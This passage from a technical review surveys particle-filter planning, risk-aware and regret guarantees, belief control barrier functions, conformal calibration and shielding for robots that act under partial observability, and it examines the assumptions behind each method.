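An error in the belief matters only if it changes what the agent does. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) analysed this in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* by treating the weighted particles as the state of a new decision process, the particle belief MDP. To simulate one step, a planner picks a particle with probability proportional to its weight, generates an observation from it, then moves all the particles and reweights them with that observation. Any sampling-based MDP planner can search this process, and each simulated step takes about $C$ times as much computation as it would with a single particle, where $C$ is the number of particles.

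Weighting the particles is essential when observations are continuous. Older planners such as POMCP and DESPOT keep only the particles whose simulated observations match exactly. No two simulated continuous readings are ever the same, so each imagined future belief shrinks to one particle, and the planner acts as if the next reading will reveal the state.

Lim and colleagues proved that the best values in the particle belief MDP are close to those in the original POMDP with high probability. Their proof uses a theoretical planner that approximates both sets of values to within $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

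$$C = \max\left\{ \Big(\frac{4 V_{\max} d_\infty}{\lambda}\Big)^2,\ \frac{64 V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\Big(D \log \frac{24\,|A|^{(D+1)/D}\, V_{\max}^2 D}{\lambda^2} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big) \right\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of steps, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. $d_\infty$ is an upper bound on how much more probable a sequence of readings can be on one path of states than on average over all paths. Neither the number of states nor the dimension appears in the formula, but a high dimension can make $d_\infty$ very large.

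Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent has three actions and a horizon of five steps. If $d_\infty = 10$, the proof guarantees value estimates accurate to within 1, on a scale from −10 to 10, with 95% confidence when the planner uses about 51 million particles. With the centimetre-accurate sensor in the 10-metre corridor, one reading can make $d_\infty$ about 400, and the same guarantee then takes about 25 billion particles. Planners often do well with a few hundred, but the proof doesn't cover so few.

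The condition on $d_\infty$ is also strict, because it must hold for every possible sequence of observations. For the robot with belief $N(0,4)$ and Gaussian sensor noise, a reading of $o$ metres gives a ratio of $\sqrt{5}\,e^{o^2/10}$, which grows without limit as the reading moves away from zero. The simplest Gaussian model therefore violates the condition unless the designer excludes extreme readings. The ratio can also grow over time. If each reading multiplies it by 1.6, as "door" did in the three-cell corridor, ten readings multiply it by about 110.

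Lim and colleagues also assume bounded rewards, a finite number of actions, and an observation likelihood that the planner can evaluate. Their result about repeated planning assumes that the agent updates its current belief exactly between decisions. The guarantee therefore covers particle error in the futures the planner simulates, but not the particle error that a deployed robot usually has in its current belief.

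### Risk-averse planning with particles

Pariente and Indelman extended this theory to their planner, which applies CVaR to each immediate cost. CVaR depends on the upper tail of the cost distribution, so an accurate average isn't enough. They measure the filter's error $\varepsilon_\ell$ at step $\ell$ as the largest gap, over all cost levels, between the true and estimated probability that the cost stays at or below that level. The error in the value of a plan is then at most

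$$\frac{\Delta c}{\alpha} \sum_{\ell} \gamma^{\ell}\, \varepsilon_\ell,$$

where $\Delta c$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a gap of 0.002 in the distribution can shift one step's CVaR by 4% of the cost range.

The factor $1/\alpha$ multiplies the total only once, but it can compound at every step in planners that apply CVaR to the value of each future belief. With $\alpha = 0.1$, compounding over five steps would increase the factor from 10 to 100,000.

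The bound holds only if likelihood ratios are limited as in Lim and colleagues' result and each $\varepsilon_\ell$ is smaller than $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, a five-step horizon and 95% confidence, the inequalities require at least 7,400 particles, even if the readings carry no information and $d_\infty = 1$. With that many particles, the error bound equals the whole range of possible total costs, so it is uninformative. Reducing it to a tenth of that range takes about 920,000 particles, or 110 million if $d_\infty = 10$.

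The experiments used 200, which Pariente and Indelman acknowledge is fewer than the theory requires. Their planners still avoided danger well. One task was a pursuit game with danger areas where each step earned +10 nine times out of ten and −90 otherwise. The expected reward there was zero, so a standard planner had no reason to stay out. It averaged 4.03 steps per episode in danger, while the version with CVaR averaged 0.04. In a task where the agent had to push an object past an obstacle, CVaR reduced collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per episode but cut the success rate from 64% to 33%.

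The counts of dangerous steps are better evidence than the main score. That score sums the CVaR costs that each planner computed from its own particles, so it would omit any danger the particles missed.

### A regret bound and its assumptions

Tan and Xu analyse an agent that also has to learn its model. They measure regret, the expected return that the agent gives up at each step by following its current policy instead of the best one. With $J$ particles over $T$ steps, the particle approximation contributes at most a constant times

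$$\frac{T}{J^{1/(2\kappa)}}, \qquad \kappa = \max\Big(1,\ \frac{\log(2 g_{\max}^2 / g_{\min}^2)}{\log(1/\gamma)}\Big),$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The observation likelihood must always lie between $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\max}$, and $g_{\min}$ must be positive. For a fixed number of particles, this part of the bound grows in proportion to the length of the run.

They tested the analysis on a version of Tiger, a small problem in which an agent listens to work out which of two doors hides a tiger. The likelihoods range from 0.15 to 0.85 and $\gamma = 0.8$. The particle error fell from 0.144 with 8 particles to 0.012 with 512, slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{J}$. The theorem guarantees a much slower decrease. Its $\kappa$ is about 18.7 for this problem, so halving the particle term takes about 170 billion times as many particles. The measured result is encouraging, but Tiger is far simpler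 than controlling a robot with a camera.

The proof also assumes strong mixing, which means that for every current state and action, the next state is drawn from one fixed common distribution with probability at least $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}} > 0$. This makes old errors in the filter decay geometrically. In the paper's Tiger problem, $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$ is 0.05.

The strong mixing assumption fits badly with irreversible accidents. A robot that has fallen down the stairs stays there, so the common distribution would have to put all its mass on the fallen state. Every action in every other state, even waiting at the far end of the corridor, would then have to cause a fall with probability at least $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$. A model in which the robot can fall permanently but can also avoid falling therefore violates the assumption. So does a model in which the map may be wrong and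 no later event can make it right.

The positive lower limit on the likelihood excludes error-free sensors, such as the one in the item search. It also excludes Gaussian noise with unlimited range, because the density of a distant reading approaches zero. Tan and Xu report that, of their own experiments, only the Tiger problem meets all of the theorem's assumptions exactly, and the simulated walking robots meet none. The results of Lim and colleagues and of Pariente and Indelman don't require mixing, but instead limit the horizon and the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence of readings.

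### Why low regret can still mean high risk

Regret compares an agent with the policy with the highest expected return. If that policy takes a dangerous shortcut, an agent can take the same shortcut and have zero regret. Lim and colleagues' bound has the same limitation because it also concerns values, which combine accident frequency with everything else that affects the return.

Even when the best policy is safe, low regret allows some accidents. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a mistake can reduce the discounted return by at most 10. An average regret of 0.1 is therefore compatible with policies whose chance of losing the full return of 10 is one percentage point higher than the best policy's. As with a bound on average constraint violation, most of the losses could come early in training.

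Increasing the penalty for a fall doesn't solve this, because it also increases $V_{\max}$. The error in the estimated value must be below 0.1% of the penalty to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a fall. With the same horizon, actions and confidence as before, Lim and colleagues' formula then requires about 800 billion particles, however large the penalty is.

A lemma in Lim and colleagues' proof is closer to a safety bound. It limits the error in the average of any bounded function under the belief. If the function is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, that average is $b(U)$, the probability restricted by a per-step chance constraint. If $d_\infty = 10$, about 900 million particles are enough to estimate $b(U)$ to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. The designer could add that margin to the filter's estimate before comparing it with the constraint's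 limit. The guarantee would still cover only one belief at a time, and only if the model is correct.

### Training a policy on particles

The planners so far search again at every decision. Abdulsamad and colleagues instead train a policy in advance, using particle filters inside another particle filter. Each outer particle is a whole history of actions and observations, with an inner filter that tracks the belief for that history. At each step:

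1. The policy chooses an action for each history.
2. The inner particles move, and the method draws a new observation from the distribution they predict.
3. The inner filter updates its weights and estimates the expected reward.
4. The outer filter multiplies the history's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{reward}}$, so resampling favours histories with high rewards.

Training then makes the actions in the surviving histories more probable. Because the simulated beliefs change with each observation, the policy can learn to look for information. In one test, an agent that could locate itself accurately only in a lit area learned to go there first and then to its target. Two methods based on QMDP, which ignores the value of future observations, struggled with this task.

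However, the method's objective is risk-seeking. It maximises $\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\eta G}]$, where $G$ is the sum of the rewards expected under successive beliefs. Suppose one policy always earns 1 and another earns 3 or −3 with equal probability. With $\eta = 1$, the gamble scores 2.3 and the certain reward scores 1, although the gamble earns 0 on average. A smaller $\eta$ brings the objective closer to the ordinary expected return but makes the training signal noisier. Abdulsamad and colleagues call the objective optimistic and leave the choice of $\eta$ as an open problem. A designer who cares about accidents would want a risk-averse objective. All the methods they compared had access to the true observation likelihood.

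### What the policy needs from the belief

A neural network usually takes a fixed-length list of numbers, while a particle belief is an unordered set of weighted points. An encoder must convert the points into such a list, and this step can lose information about a danger that the filter has represented correctly. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, tested this step in isolation on eight tasks. Within each task, they kept the source of the belief and the learning algorithm fixed and changed only the encoder.

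The simplest encoder computes the mean and covariance of the particles. Deep Sets processes each particle separately and adds up the results, while a Set Transformer also compares particles with one another. An encoder can be trained together with the policy from rewards alone, or it can be pretrained on another task. Gupta and colleagues tried two pretraining tasks, reconstructing the whole set of particles and predicting a quantity chosen for its relevance to the decision. The table gives success rates in percent, except for Beacon Sweep, where it gives the share of beacons reached. In the last two columns, the encoder stayed fixed after pretraining.

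| Task | Mean and covariance | Deep Sets, rewards only | Set Transformer, rewards only | Set Transformer, reconstruction first | Set Transformer, relevant quantity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car–Flag | 80 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Ant Tag | 55 | 85 | 87 | 79 | 87 |
| Lantern Ant Tag | 32 | 59 | 43 | 40 | 36 |
| Hideout Ant Tag | 29 | 75 | 73 | 73 | 71 |
| Odd–Even | 31 | 31 | 22 | 62 | 87 |
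| Beacon Sweep | 22 | 97 | 21 | 87 | 100 |
| Faint Beacon | 13 | 18 | 12 | 13 | 88 |
| Diffuse Beacon | 13 | 15 | 11 | 13 | 91 |

Hideout Ant Tag repeats the two-hump problem in a form where the mistake is dangerous. A simulated four-legged robot has to catch a target in one of two dens on opposite sides of the arena's centre. The near den is 2.4 units from the centre and holds the target with probability 0.74, while the far den is 6.75 units from it, so the belief's mean is at the centre. A second version of the task mirrors both dens through the centre, which leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. In each version, the other version's dens are deadly. A policy that receives only the mean and covariance can't tell which dens are safe, and it succeeded 29% of the time. Most other encoders scored between 70% and 75%, close to the 74% chance that the target is in the near den, so their policies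 may have learned to search mainly there.

In the beacon tasks, five survivors send radio signals, and the policy receives particles that show where the signals come from. In Faint Beacon it must go to the survivor with the fewest particles, and in Diffuse Beacon to the one whose particles are most spread out. The particles are drawn directly from the correct distribution, so filter errors can't explain a failure. Reconstruction training raised the Set Transformer's score from 21% to 87% in Beacon Sweep, where the agent only has to visit every cluster. But the score stayed at 13% in the two tasks that require comparing clusters. Training on the position of the correct cluster raised it to 88% and 91%. An encoding can therefore preserve the belief's overall shape and still be a poor input for the decision.

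Similarly, a reconstruction loss seems unlikely to preserve information about rare dangers, because moving a particle that holds 0.1% of the weight changes the average reconstruction error very little, even if that particle is the only one beyond the top step.

Training a model to predict a relevant quantity can also hurt performance. In Lantern Ant Tag, the robot can see its target only at close range, so it must search under great uncertainty. Deep Sets succeeded 59% of the time when it learned from rewards alone, but only 30% of the time when it was first trained to predict the target's position and then frozen. Gupta and colleagues attribute such losses to replacing the belief with a point estimate, which discards the uncertainty that the policy needs to plan its search.

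## Checking actions against the risk under the current belief

A policy that makes poor use of its belief can still be safe if another component checks its actions. A safety filter estimates the risk of each proposed action under the current belief and corrects the action if the risk is too high. The proposals can come from any source, including reinforcement learning. Many filters for continuous states use control barrier functions, which control engineers developed for robots whose state is known.

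### Barrier functions for a known state

Suppose the stairs begin 5 metres along the corridor and the robot sets its speed $u$ directly. The function $h(x) = 5 - x$ is its safety margin, positive on the floor and negative past the top step. The barrier condition limits how fast the margin may shrink:

$$\frac{d}{dt} h(x) \ge -k\, h(x).$$

With $k = 1$ per second, this means $u \le 5 - x$. The robot may drive towards the stairs at up to 1 metre per second when it is one metre away, and at up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. The margin then shrinks no faster than $e^{-t}$, so it never reaches zero.

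If the policy proposes 0.8 metres per second at half a metre from the stairs, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5. With several controls and obstacles, the filter solves a quadratic program to find the command closest to the proposed one that meets the barrier condition for every obstacle. When the robot's motion depends linearly on the command, each condition is a linear inequality, and a computer can solve the program in milliseconds.

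The condition must be stricter when the robot's motion is random, because a single jolt could carry the robot over the edge. Vahs and colleagues use the reciprocal $1/h$, which grows without limit as the margin $h$ shrinks. When the robot is very close to the edge, the condition makes it retreat at a speed of about $\sigma^2/h$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. A robot that can always retreat this fast stays out of the unsafe set with probability 1.

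### From a known state to a belief

The first barrier methods for POMDPs checked policies without correcting them. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* treats the Bayes filter of a finite POMDP as a switched system, in which the action selects the update formula and the observation is an input to it. A barrier certificate is then a function of the belief that defines a boundary between the initial beliefs and those that put too much probability on unsafe states. No update can carry the belief across this boundary. Each update in a finite POMDP is a ratio of polynomials, so a computer can search for a polynomial certificate with a sum-of-squares program, a convex optimisation that proves a polynomial non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

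The certificate has to hold for every observation. In the three-cell corridor, driving right and then reading "door" puts 0.72 of the belief in cell 3, so under a limit of 0.5 no certificate exists for a policy that starts by driving right. But the certificate has one variable for each state, which rules out continuous state spaces, and it doesn't provide an alternative action.

In 2023, Vahs, Pek and Tumova published a belief barrier function for choosing commands when the belief is Gaussian. For a straight edge, the barrier is the mean distance to the edge minus a number of standard deviations set by the risk limit (1.64 for 5%). For a robot with belief $N(2.4,\ 0.8)$ and stairs at 5 metres, the barrier is $2.6 - 1.64 \times 0.89$, or about 1.1 metres. Vahs and Tumova extended the idea to particle filters in 2024. Both versions limit the risk at each moment, not over a whole run.

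### The filter with particles

The 2026 method of Vahs and colleagues limits the risk over the whole interval between two sensor readings. It stacks all the particles into one large state, which for 8,000 particles with two coordinates of position and two of velocity has 32,000 dimensions. The large state is manageable because every particle moves separately under the same command. In each interval the filter works as follows:

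1. After a reading, it reweights and resamples the particles and records each one's current safety margin.
2. As the particles move, each with its own random noise, it lowers a particle's record whenever the margin reaches a new minimum.
3. It sorts the $N$ particles by their records and selects the best $\lceil (N+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where $\delta$ is the risk allowed in the interval.
4. It solves a quadratic program for the command closest to the proposed one that meets the barrier condition for every selected particle.

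The filter needs the running record because a particle might enter the unsafe set and leave it again, which would make it look safe if judged only by its final position. With 2,000 particles and $\delta = 0.01$, the filter protects 1,981 and may ignore the 19 with the worst records.

The number of particles to protect comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds from samples without assuming the shape of their distribution. Let $Z, Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ be independent draws from one distribution, and sort the last $N$ so that $Z_{(1)} \le \dots \le Z_{(N)}$, with $Z_{(N+1)} = \infty$. Then

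$$P\big(Z \le Z_{(r)}\big) \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad r = \lceil (N+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

This is because a new draw is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the order. With 19 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the largest sample, and the new draw exceeds it one time in 20. With 18 samples, $r$ is 19, so the threshold is infinite and the statement is useless. The lemma needs at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ samples, which is 19 for $\delta = 0.05$, 99 for 0.01 and 999 for 0.001.

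The 95% is an average over all the sample sets that could have been drawn. For about 14% of sets of 19 samples, the chance that a new draw exceeds the threshold is above 10%. With 2,000 samples, that chance is usually between 4% and 6%.

In the filter, $Z$ is minus the real robot's lowest margin during the interval, and the samples are the same quantity for the particles. If all the protected particles stay safe, the threshold is at most zero, and Vahs and colleagues conclude that the robot stays safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

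### Are the particles independent draws?

That conclusion assumes that the resampled particles are independent draws from the true belief. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails with few particles, but they say that it becomes true as the number grows and that other researchers have designed resampling schemes with independent draws. Their own filter uses low-variance resampling, which spaces the draws evenly and so makes them dependent.

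Copies are the larger problem. Suppose that after a reading, the 2,000 particles are 40 copies each of 50 independent states. The filter may ignore 19 particles, which is fewer than the 40 copies of any one state, so it protects all 50 states. But the robot's margin is worse than the margins of all 50 with probability 1/51, or about 2%, which is twice the limit. With ten distinct states, the probability is 9%. Motion noise soon separates the copies, but they still aren't independent because they share an origin. When most of the weight collapses onto a few particles, even thousands of particles may contain fewer distinct states than the lemma requires.

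A belief is the "true belief" only if the transition model and observation likelihood are also correct. The method never compares the particles with the real robot, so a worn sensor would distort both the belief and the threshold.

A subtler problem is that the filter chooses its command based on the particles. Suppose 19 particles show the robot's possible sideways positions in front of a doorway, and the filter steers so that all 19 pass through. If the doorway is only just wide enough for them, the robot hits the frame whenever its true position is to the left or the right of all the particles. That happens with probability 2/20, or 10%, although the lemma seems to allow only 5%. With 1,999 particles, the same effect raises the risk from 0.05% to 0.1%, so the added risk is much smaller with more particles. But a filter that adjusts its command many times a second also reacts to each particle's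 random slips, and it can't measure the robot's own. Vahs and colleagues argue that the particle paths stay independent because each has its own starting point and noise, but their proof doesn't account for the shared command, which depends on all the particles.

The theorem also assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution. Every particle receives the same command, so if one group of particles is very close to a drop on the left and another to a drop on the right, no command moves both away. Limited speed can also leave the program without a solution, even with only one drop. In one of the paper's test problems, the noise has strength 0.01 and the robot's speed is at most about 10, so the robot can't retreat fast enough once it is within about 0.00001 units of the edge. That distance is negligible, but it would be larger for a heavier robot in strong wind.

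### When a reading makes the belief unsafe

The filter can steer the particles between readings, but no command can prevent the belief from jumping when a reading arrives. Vahs and colleagues therefore assume that a belief within the risk limit before a reading stays within it afterwards. They report seeing no violations in their simulations or experiments.

Probability theory gives a reason to expect violations elsewhere. As Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) note in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, the risk after a reading, averaged over all possible readings, equals the risk before it:

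$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[b'(U)\big] = \bar b(U).$$

If some readings lower the risk, others must raise it. Suppose the predicted belief gives a 0.5% chance of being in the unsafe set, under a limit of 1%. A warning reading has probability 0.5 inside the unsafe set and 0.05 outside it, so receiving one raises the risk to 4.8%. About one update in 19 gives a warning, so under these conditions a sensor that reports five times a second would produce one roughly every four seconds. The risk stays under the limit after every update only if the predicted risk is far enough below it to allow for the worst reading, or if the readings carry little information about the danger.

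Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, replace the assumption with an explicit margin. Their robot knows its own position but not how many moving objects surround it, and an object can suddenly come into view from behind an obstruction. Their particles represent the expected number $\Lambda$ of objects in the region that would make the robot unsafe, and under their model the probability that the region is empty is $e^{-\Lambda}$. The filter enforces a risk limit of $\tau - \epsilon$ between readings, and the belief still meets the looser limit $\tau$ after any reading that raises $\Lambda$ by at most

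$$\ln\Big(1 + \frac{\epsilon}{1-\tau}\Big).$$

With $\tau = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.04$, a reading may add 0.041 expected objects. This covers one reading. For it to cover the next, the belief must first return below the stricter limit. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their controller doesn't enforce this return.

In simulation, their robot had to keep four moving objects within its field of view. With a risk limit of 1%, no object left the view in 100 runs. With a limit of 20%, an object left the view in 5 runs. A filter that reduced each cluster of particles to its mean failed in 49 runs, and one that reduced each cluster to its most probable particle failed in 31. In three obstacle-avoidance tasks, the robot collided in at most 1% of runs, compared with 19%, 24% and 64% when it used a filter based only on the latest sensor points. This comparison mostly measures the value of tracking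 how obstacles move, because that filter treated them as stationary.

They also tested the filter on a sonar-equipped underwater robot, which avoided wooden laths and another moving robot in a tank. In these tests, they let the program violate the barrier condition at a heavy penalty so that it always returned a command in time. The formal guarantee doesn't cover commands that violate the condition.

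### From one interval to a whole run

Vahs and colleagues multiply the guarantees for individual intervals, so a run with $M$ readings stays safe throughout with probability at least $(1-\delta)^M$. Their simulations last up to 10 seconds with five readings a second, so $M$ is at most 50.

| Allowed risk per interval | Guaranteed safety over 50 intervals |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
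| 0.02% | 99% |

The last row needs about 5,000 particles even if all are independent. For a total risk of $\delta_a$ over $M$ intervals, the allowance per interval is $1 - (1-\delta_a)^{1/M}$. The formula printed in the paper has $\delta_a$ in place of $1-\delta_a$. For a total risk of 1% over 50 intervals, it would allow 8.8% in each.

Multiplying also assumes that surviving the earlier intervals doesn't make the next one more dangerous. Without that assumption, Boole's inequality guarantees only a 50% chance of staying safe where the table has 61%.

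### Gathering information in order to stay safe

A safety filter can always reduce risk by stopping the robot, and it often has to when the belief is vague. In the Constrained Bumper task, where a robot locates itself by bumping into walls, a 1% risk limit per interval would have kept the robot from moving at all under its initial belief, so Vahs and colleagues raised the limit to 10%.

A separate learned controller narrows the belief. Its measure of uncertainty is the radius of a ball around the mean of the particles that contains the true state with, say, 99% probability, again according to the conformal lemma. The controller is a reinforcement learning agent trained on simulated beliefs. At each step until the ball is small enough, it receives a penalty that grows with the radius. Its network encodes the particles much as Deep Sets does, but takes the maximum of each feature across the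 particles instead of the sum.

The learned value function then serves as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall on average until the robot reaches its target. Here $W$ is the expected total penalty still to come. If the next penalty is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the optimal action gives an expected next value of $(W - 1)/0.99$, which is about 8.1 when $W = 9$. A simple controller proposes an action that drives the mean of the belief towards the goal, and the information controller changes this action only as much as needed to make $W$ fall fast enough. The safety filter is applied last and can override the result.

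The decrease is proven only for the exact optimal value function. In a small test with two particles, a learned value function decreased as required in 98% of sampled cases outside the target set, and the simulated belief always reached that set.

The main simulations used two tasks with 100 runs each. In Constrained Lightdark, a robot on a line must reach the centre and avoid an unsafe region at one end, but its sensor works best at the edge of that region. In Constrained Antenna, a robot moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna. The baselines were two constrained tree-search planners, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW. The table gives percentages of runs, with a planning step of 0.1 seconds for the baselines.

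| Controller | Lightdark: reached goal | Lightdark: stayed safe | Lightdark: both | Antenna: reached goal | Antenna: stayed safe | Antenna: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal controller only | 51 | 100 | 51 | 53 | 37 | 33 |
| Goal controller and safety filter | 51 | 100 | 51 | 5 | 98 | 5 |
| Goal and information controllers | 100 | 3 | 3 | 97 | 41 | 40 |
| All three | 99 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 98 | 95 |
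| CPOMCPOW | 52 | 86 | 47 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CPFT-DPW | 66 | 79 | 56 | 0 | 99 | 0 |

In the middle rows, without the filter, the information controller drove the robot straight to where the sensor readings were best and into the unsafe region. In the Antenna task, using the filter without the information controller kept the robot safe but almost never let it reach the goal.

The comparison with tree search is weaker evidence. Those planners limit an expected cost, and Vahs and colleagues gave them distance to the goal as the reward and distance to the unsafe set as the cost, so they solved a different problem from the one they were scored on. The step length also mattered. With one-second steps, CPFT-DPW reached the Lightdark goal in 90% of runs but stayed safe in only 35%. This fits the argument by Vahs and colleagues that safety needs fast reactions while information gathering needs planning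 far ahead.

The safety rates of 98% and 100% are far above the 61% that the theory guarantees for 50 readings. However, a true violation rate of up to about 3% could still produce 100 runs without a violation.

In the Bumper task, the robot stayed safe in 97% of runs when it had to localise itself quickly, and its path averaged 7.1 metres. When Vahs and colleagues relaxed that requirement but kept the same filter settings, the average path fell to 4.2 metres and the safety rate to 88%. The amount of information the robot gathers therefore affects its safety even with a filter in place. In some runs, after a bump had split the belief into separate groups, the goal controller kept pushing towards the unsafe set and the filter kept stopping it, so the robot got stuck. Vahs and colleagues freed it by adding a rule that moved it in the most informative direction after one second without progress.

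Vahs and colleagues also ran the system on a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. The platform used a motion sensor to detect impacts with the walls, as a spacecraft robot might after its cameras failed. The filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles, and they took the information controller directly from simulation. In one run, the platform bumped the top wall after 12 seconds, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped a wall again after 41 seconds to confirm that it had reached its goal. They show individual runs but no success rate, so the hardware tests are better evidence of speed and feasibility than of how safe the system is.

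### Calibrating on measured errors

A designer who doubts the particles' accuracy can measure the estimation error directly. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, assume that the true state is available during offline test runs, for example from a motion-capture system. For each run, they record the largest distance between the true and estimated states at any sampling time, then apply the conformal lemma to these maximum distances. With 19 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the resulting radius is the largest error recorded in any run.

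Each sample is a whole run, so the bound covers all sampling times of a new run together, and probabilities don't have to be multiplied across readings. Between sampling times, the radius grows at a rate derived from the dynamics and the noise limits. The filter then enlarges every obstacle by that radius. It also computes in advance the estimated states from which the robot can stay safe under the worst disturbance.

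This approach can make the filter overly cautious. With the distance sensor and two equal humps at $+2.4$ and $-2.4$, an estimator that reports 0 is always wrong by about 2.4 metres, so the filter would enlarge every obstacle by at least that much. A particle belief would show that the true position is almost certainly not between the humps. The advance computation also uses a grid over the state, so it is impractical for a 12-dimensional state.

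The calibration runs must be exchangeable with the deployed run, which means that their order carries no information, as if all had come from the same process. A filter makes this hard to satisfy because it needs the radius before it can operate, but once it operates, it changes where the robot goes and perhaps how large the errors are. A radius measured under the old controller may therefore not hold under the new one. Jahanshahi and Chen assume that the calibration and deployed runs share the same closed-loop process.

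### Searching ahead over beliefs

A barrier filter reacts to the current belief, while a tree-search planner also considers beliefs that future readings might produce. The planner can therefore test the assumption that Vahs and colleagues have to make about belief updates. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many sequences of actions and readings from the current belief, and runs more simulations of actions that have done well in earlier ones.

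Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner checks each simulated belief twice, once after the action and once after the reading. If the probability of being safe falls below the limit in either check, the planner deletes the action from the tree. The first check catches dangers that the second can miss. If the predicted probability of being safe is below the limit, at least one reading must lead to a probability below it too, because the average over readings equals the prediction. A planner that simulates only three readings may miss every such reading. Passing the first check doesn't prove that every reading is harmless, so the planner needs both.

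When the planner deletes an action, it also subtracts that action's simulated rewards from the values of earlier actions, all the way back to the root. Planners that put a weight on cost, including CPFT-DPW, leave these contributions in. A good route past a hazard then looks bad because the search once simulated turning into the hazard from there. In one simulated example with a robot vacuum cleaner, CPFT-DPW moved as far as possible from a forbidden rectangle, while the planner that deletes actions went around it to the exit.

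The planner can stop at any time with a tree that contains only actions that have passed every check so far. The checks cover only the simulated readings and the particles that represent each belief, and Zhitnikov and Indelman leave the filter's randomness to future work. Their method also requires bounded motion noise, because with unbounded Gaussian noise a long enough search would eventually find a dangerous outcome for every action and delete them all. *REBA* (2026), a later online planner for continuous POMDPs, aims at long-run task goals instead of safety limits.

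### Danger between two readings

Tree search usually checks beliefs only at fixed steps, so it can miss danger between them. For example, a robot might pass the corner of a table halfway between two steps. If its position has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres and its clearance is 1 metre at both steps, the collision risk at each step is about 0.04%. If its clearance at the corner is 30 centimetres, the risk there is 16%.

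Mazouz, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning*, use a belief barrier function to check the whole path between sensor readings. Their planner runs before the robot starts and assumes linear motion, a linear sensor and Gaussian noise. It tracks two covariances, one for the error in the robot's future estimate and one for how far that estimate may deviate from the planned path. Their sum describes where the robot might be, given what is known at planning time. The planner also limits the probability that the feedback controller will command more than the motors can deliver.

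They compared this planner in simulations with a version that checks the risk only when a reading arrives. The limit on the combined risk at each moment was 10%. The table gives percentages for the four hardest environments and one of two search algorithms. The other algorithm gave similar results.

| | Env. 3 | Env. 4 | Env. 5 | Env. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival, continuous check | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
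| Safe arrival, check at readings | 65 | 31 | 15 | 6 |
| Risk limit held, continuous check | 100 | 98 | 97 | 91 |
| Risk limit held, check at readings | 61 | 14 | 4 | 0 |

The continuous check took little extra time. In the last environment, with the simpler robot, planning took 8.3 seconds on average, compared with 9.0 for the other version. In theory every finished plan should respect the risk limit, but the program tests the condition only on a fine grid of times and is approximate between them, which may explain the 91%.

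These plans don't need to assume that readings leave the belief safe. The planner averages over all the readings the robot might receive, so at each reading the first covariance falls and the second rises by exactly the same amount, and the total risk doesn't jump. During the run the robot receives only one of those readings, and if that reading moves the estimate towards an obstacle, the risk under the robot's own belief can exceed the limit the plan met.

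## Guarding against every state that is still possible

Most of the action checks in the previous section compare an estimated probability of danger with a limit, so they are only as reliable as the estimate. A shield can work without estimated probabilities by using a list of the states the agent could be in and blocking any action that could make an accident unavoidable from even one of them.

That list is the belief support. If it is $B$ and the robot takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, the new support is

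$$B' = \{\, s' : T(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } Z(o \mid s', a) > 0 \,\}.$$

The update depends on which moves and readings are possible, not on how probable they are, so it doesn't require computing likelihoods or the evidence. Wear on the door sensor made the Bayes filter understate the danger by half, but it doesn't change the support because the sensor can still give either reading in any cell.

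For the same reason, a reading shortens the list only if it is impossible in some states, and the door sensor's readings never are.

### A shield on a small grid

A robot starts in the top row of this grid and has to reach one of the goals in the bottom row.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start | floor | floor | floor |
| Bottom row | stairs | goal | stairs | goal |

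Driving left or right moves it one square with probability 0.9 and two squares with probability 0.1, but never through a wall. Driving down always works. An error-free touch sensor reads "wall" in columns 1 and 4 but doesn't distinguish between them.

The robot drives right and reads "no wall". It is now in column 2 with probability 0.9 and in column 3 with probability 0.1. Driving down from column 2 would reach a goal, but the shield blocks that action because the robot would fall down the stairs if it were in column 3.

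The shield does allow another drive to the right. If the sensor then reads "wall", the robot must be in column 4 and may drive down. If it reads "no wall", the robot must be in column 3, and one more drive takes it to column 4. The shield adds one or two moves and removes a 10% risk of a fall. It would add as many moves even if the robot slipped two squares only once in a billion drives.

### Computing the winning region

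A support is winning if some policy that starts from it reaches the goal with probability 1 and the unsafe set with probability 0. A winning region is a set of such supports, and the shield allows an action only if every support the action could lead to is in the region. The region should also be productive, meaning that every support in it has a path to the goal that stays inside the region. Otherwise the agent could stay safe but never reach the goal. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* uses productive regions to restrict a planner that searches at run time.

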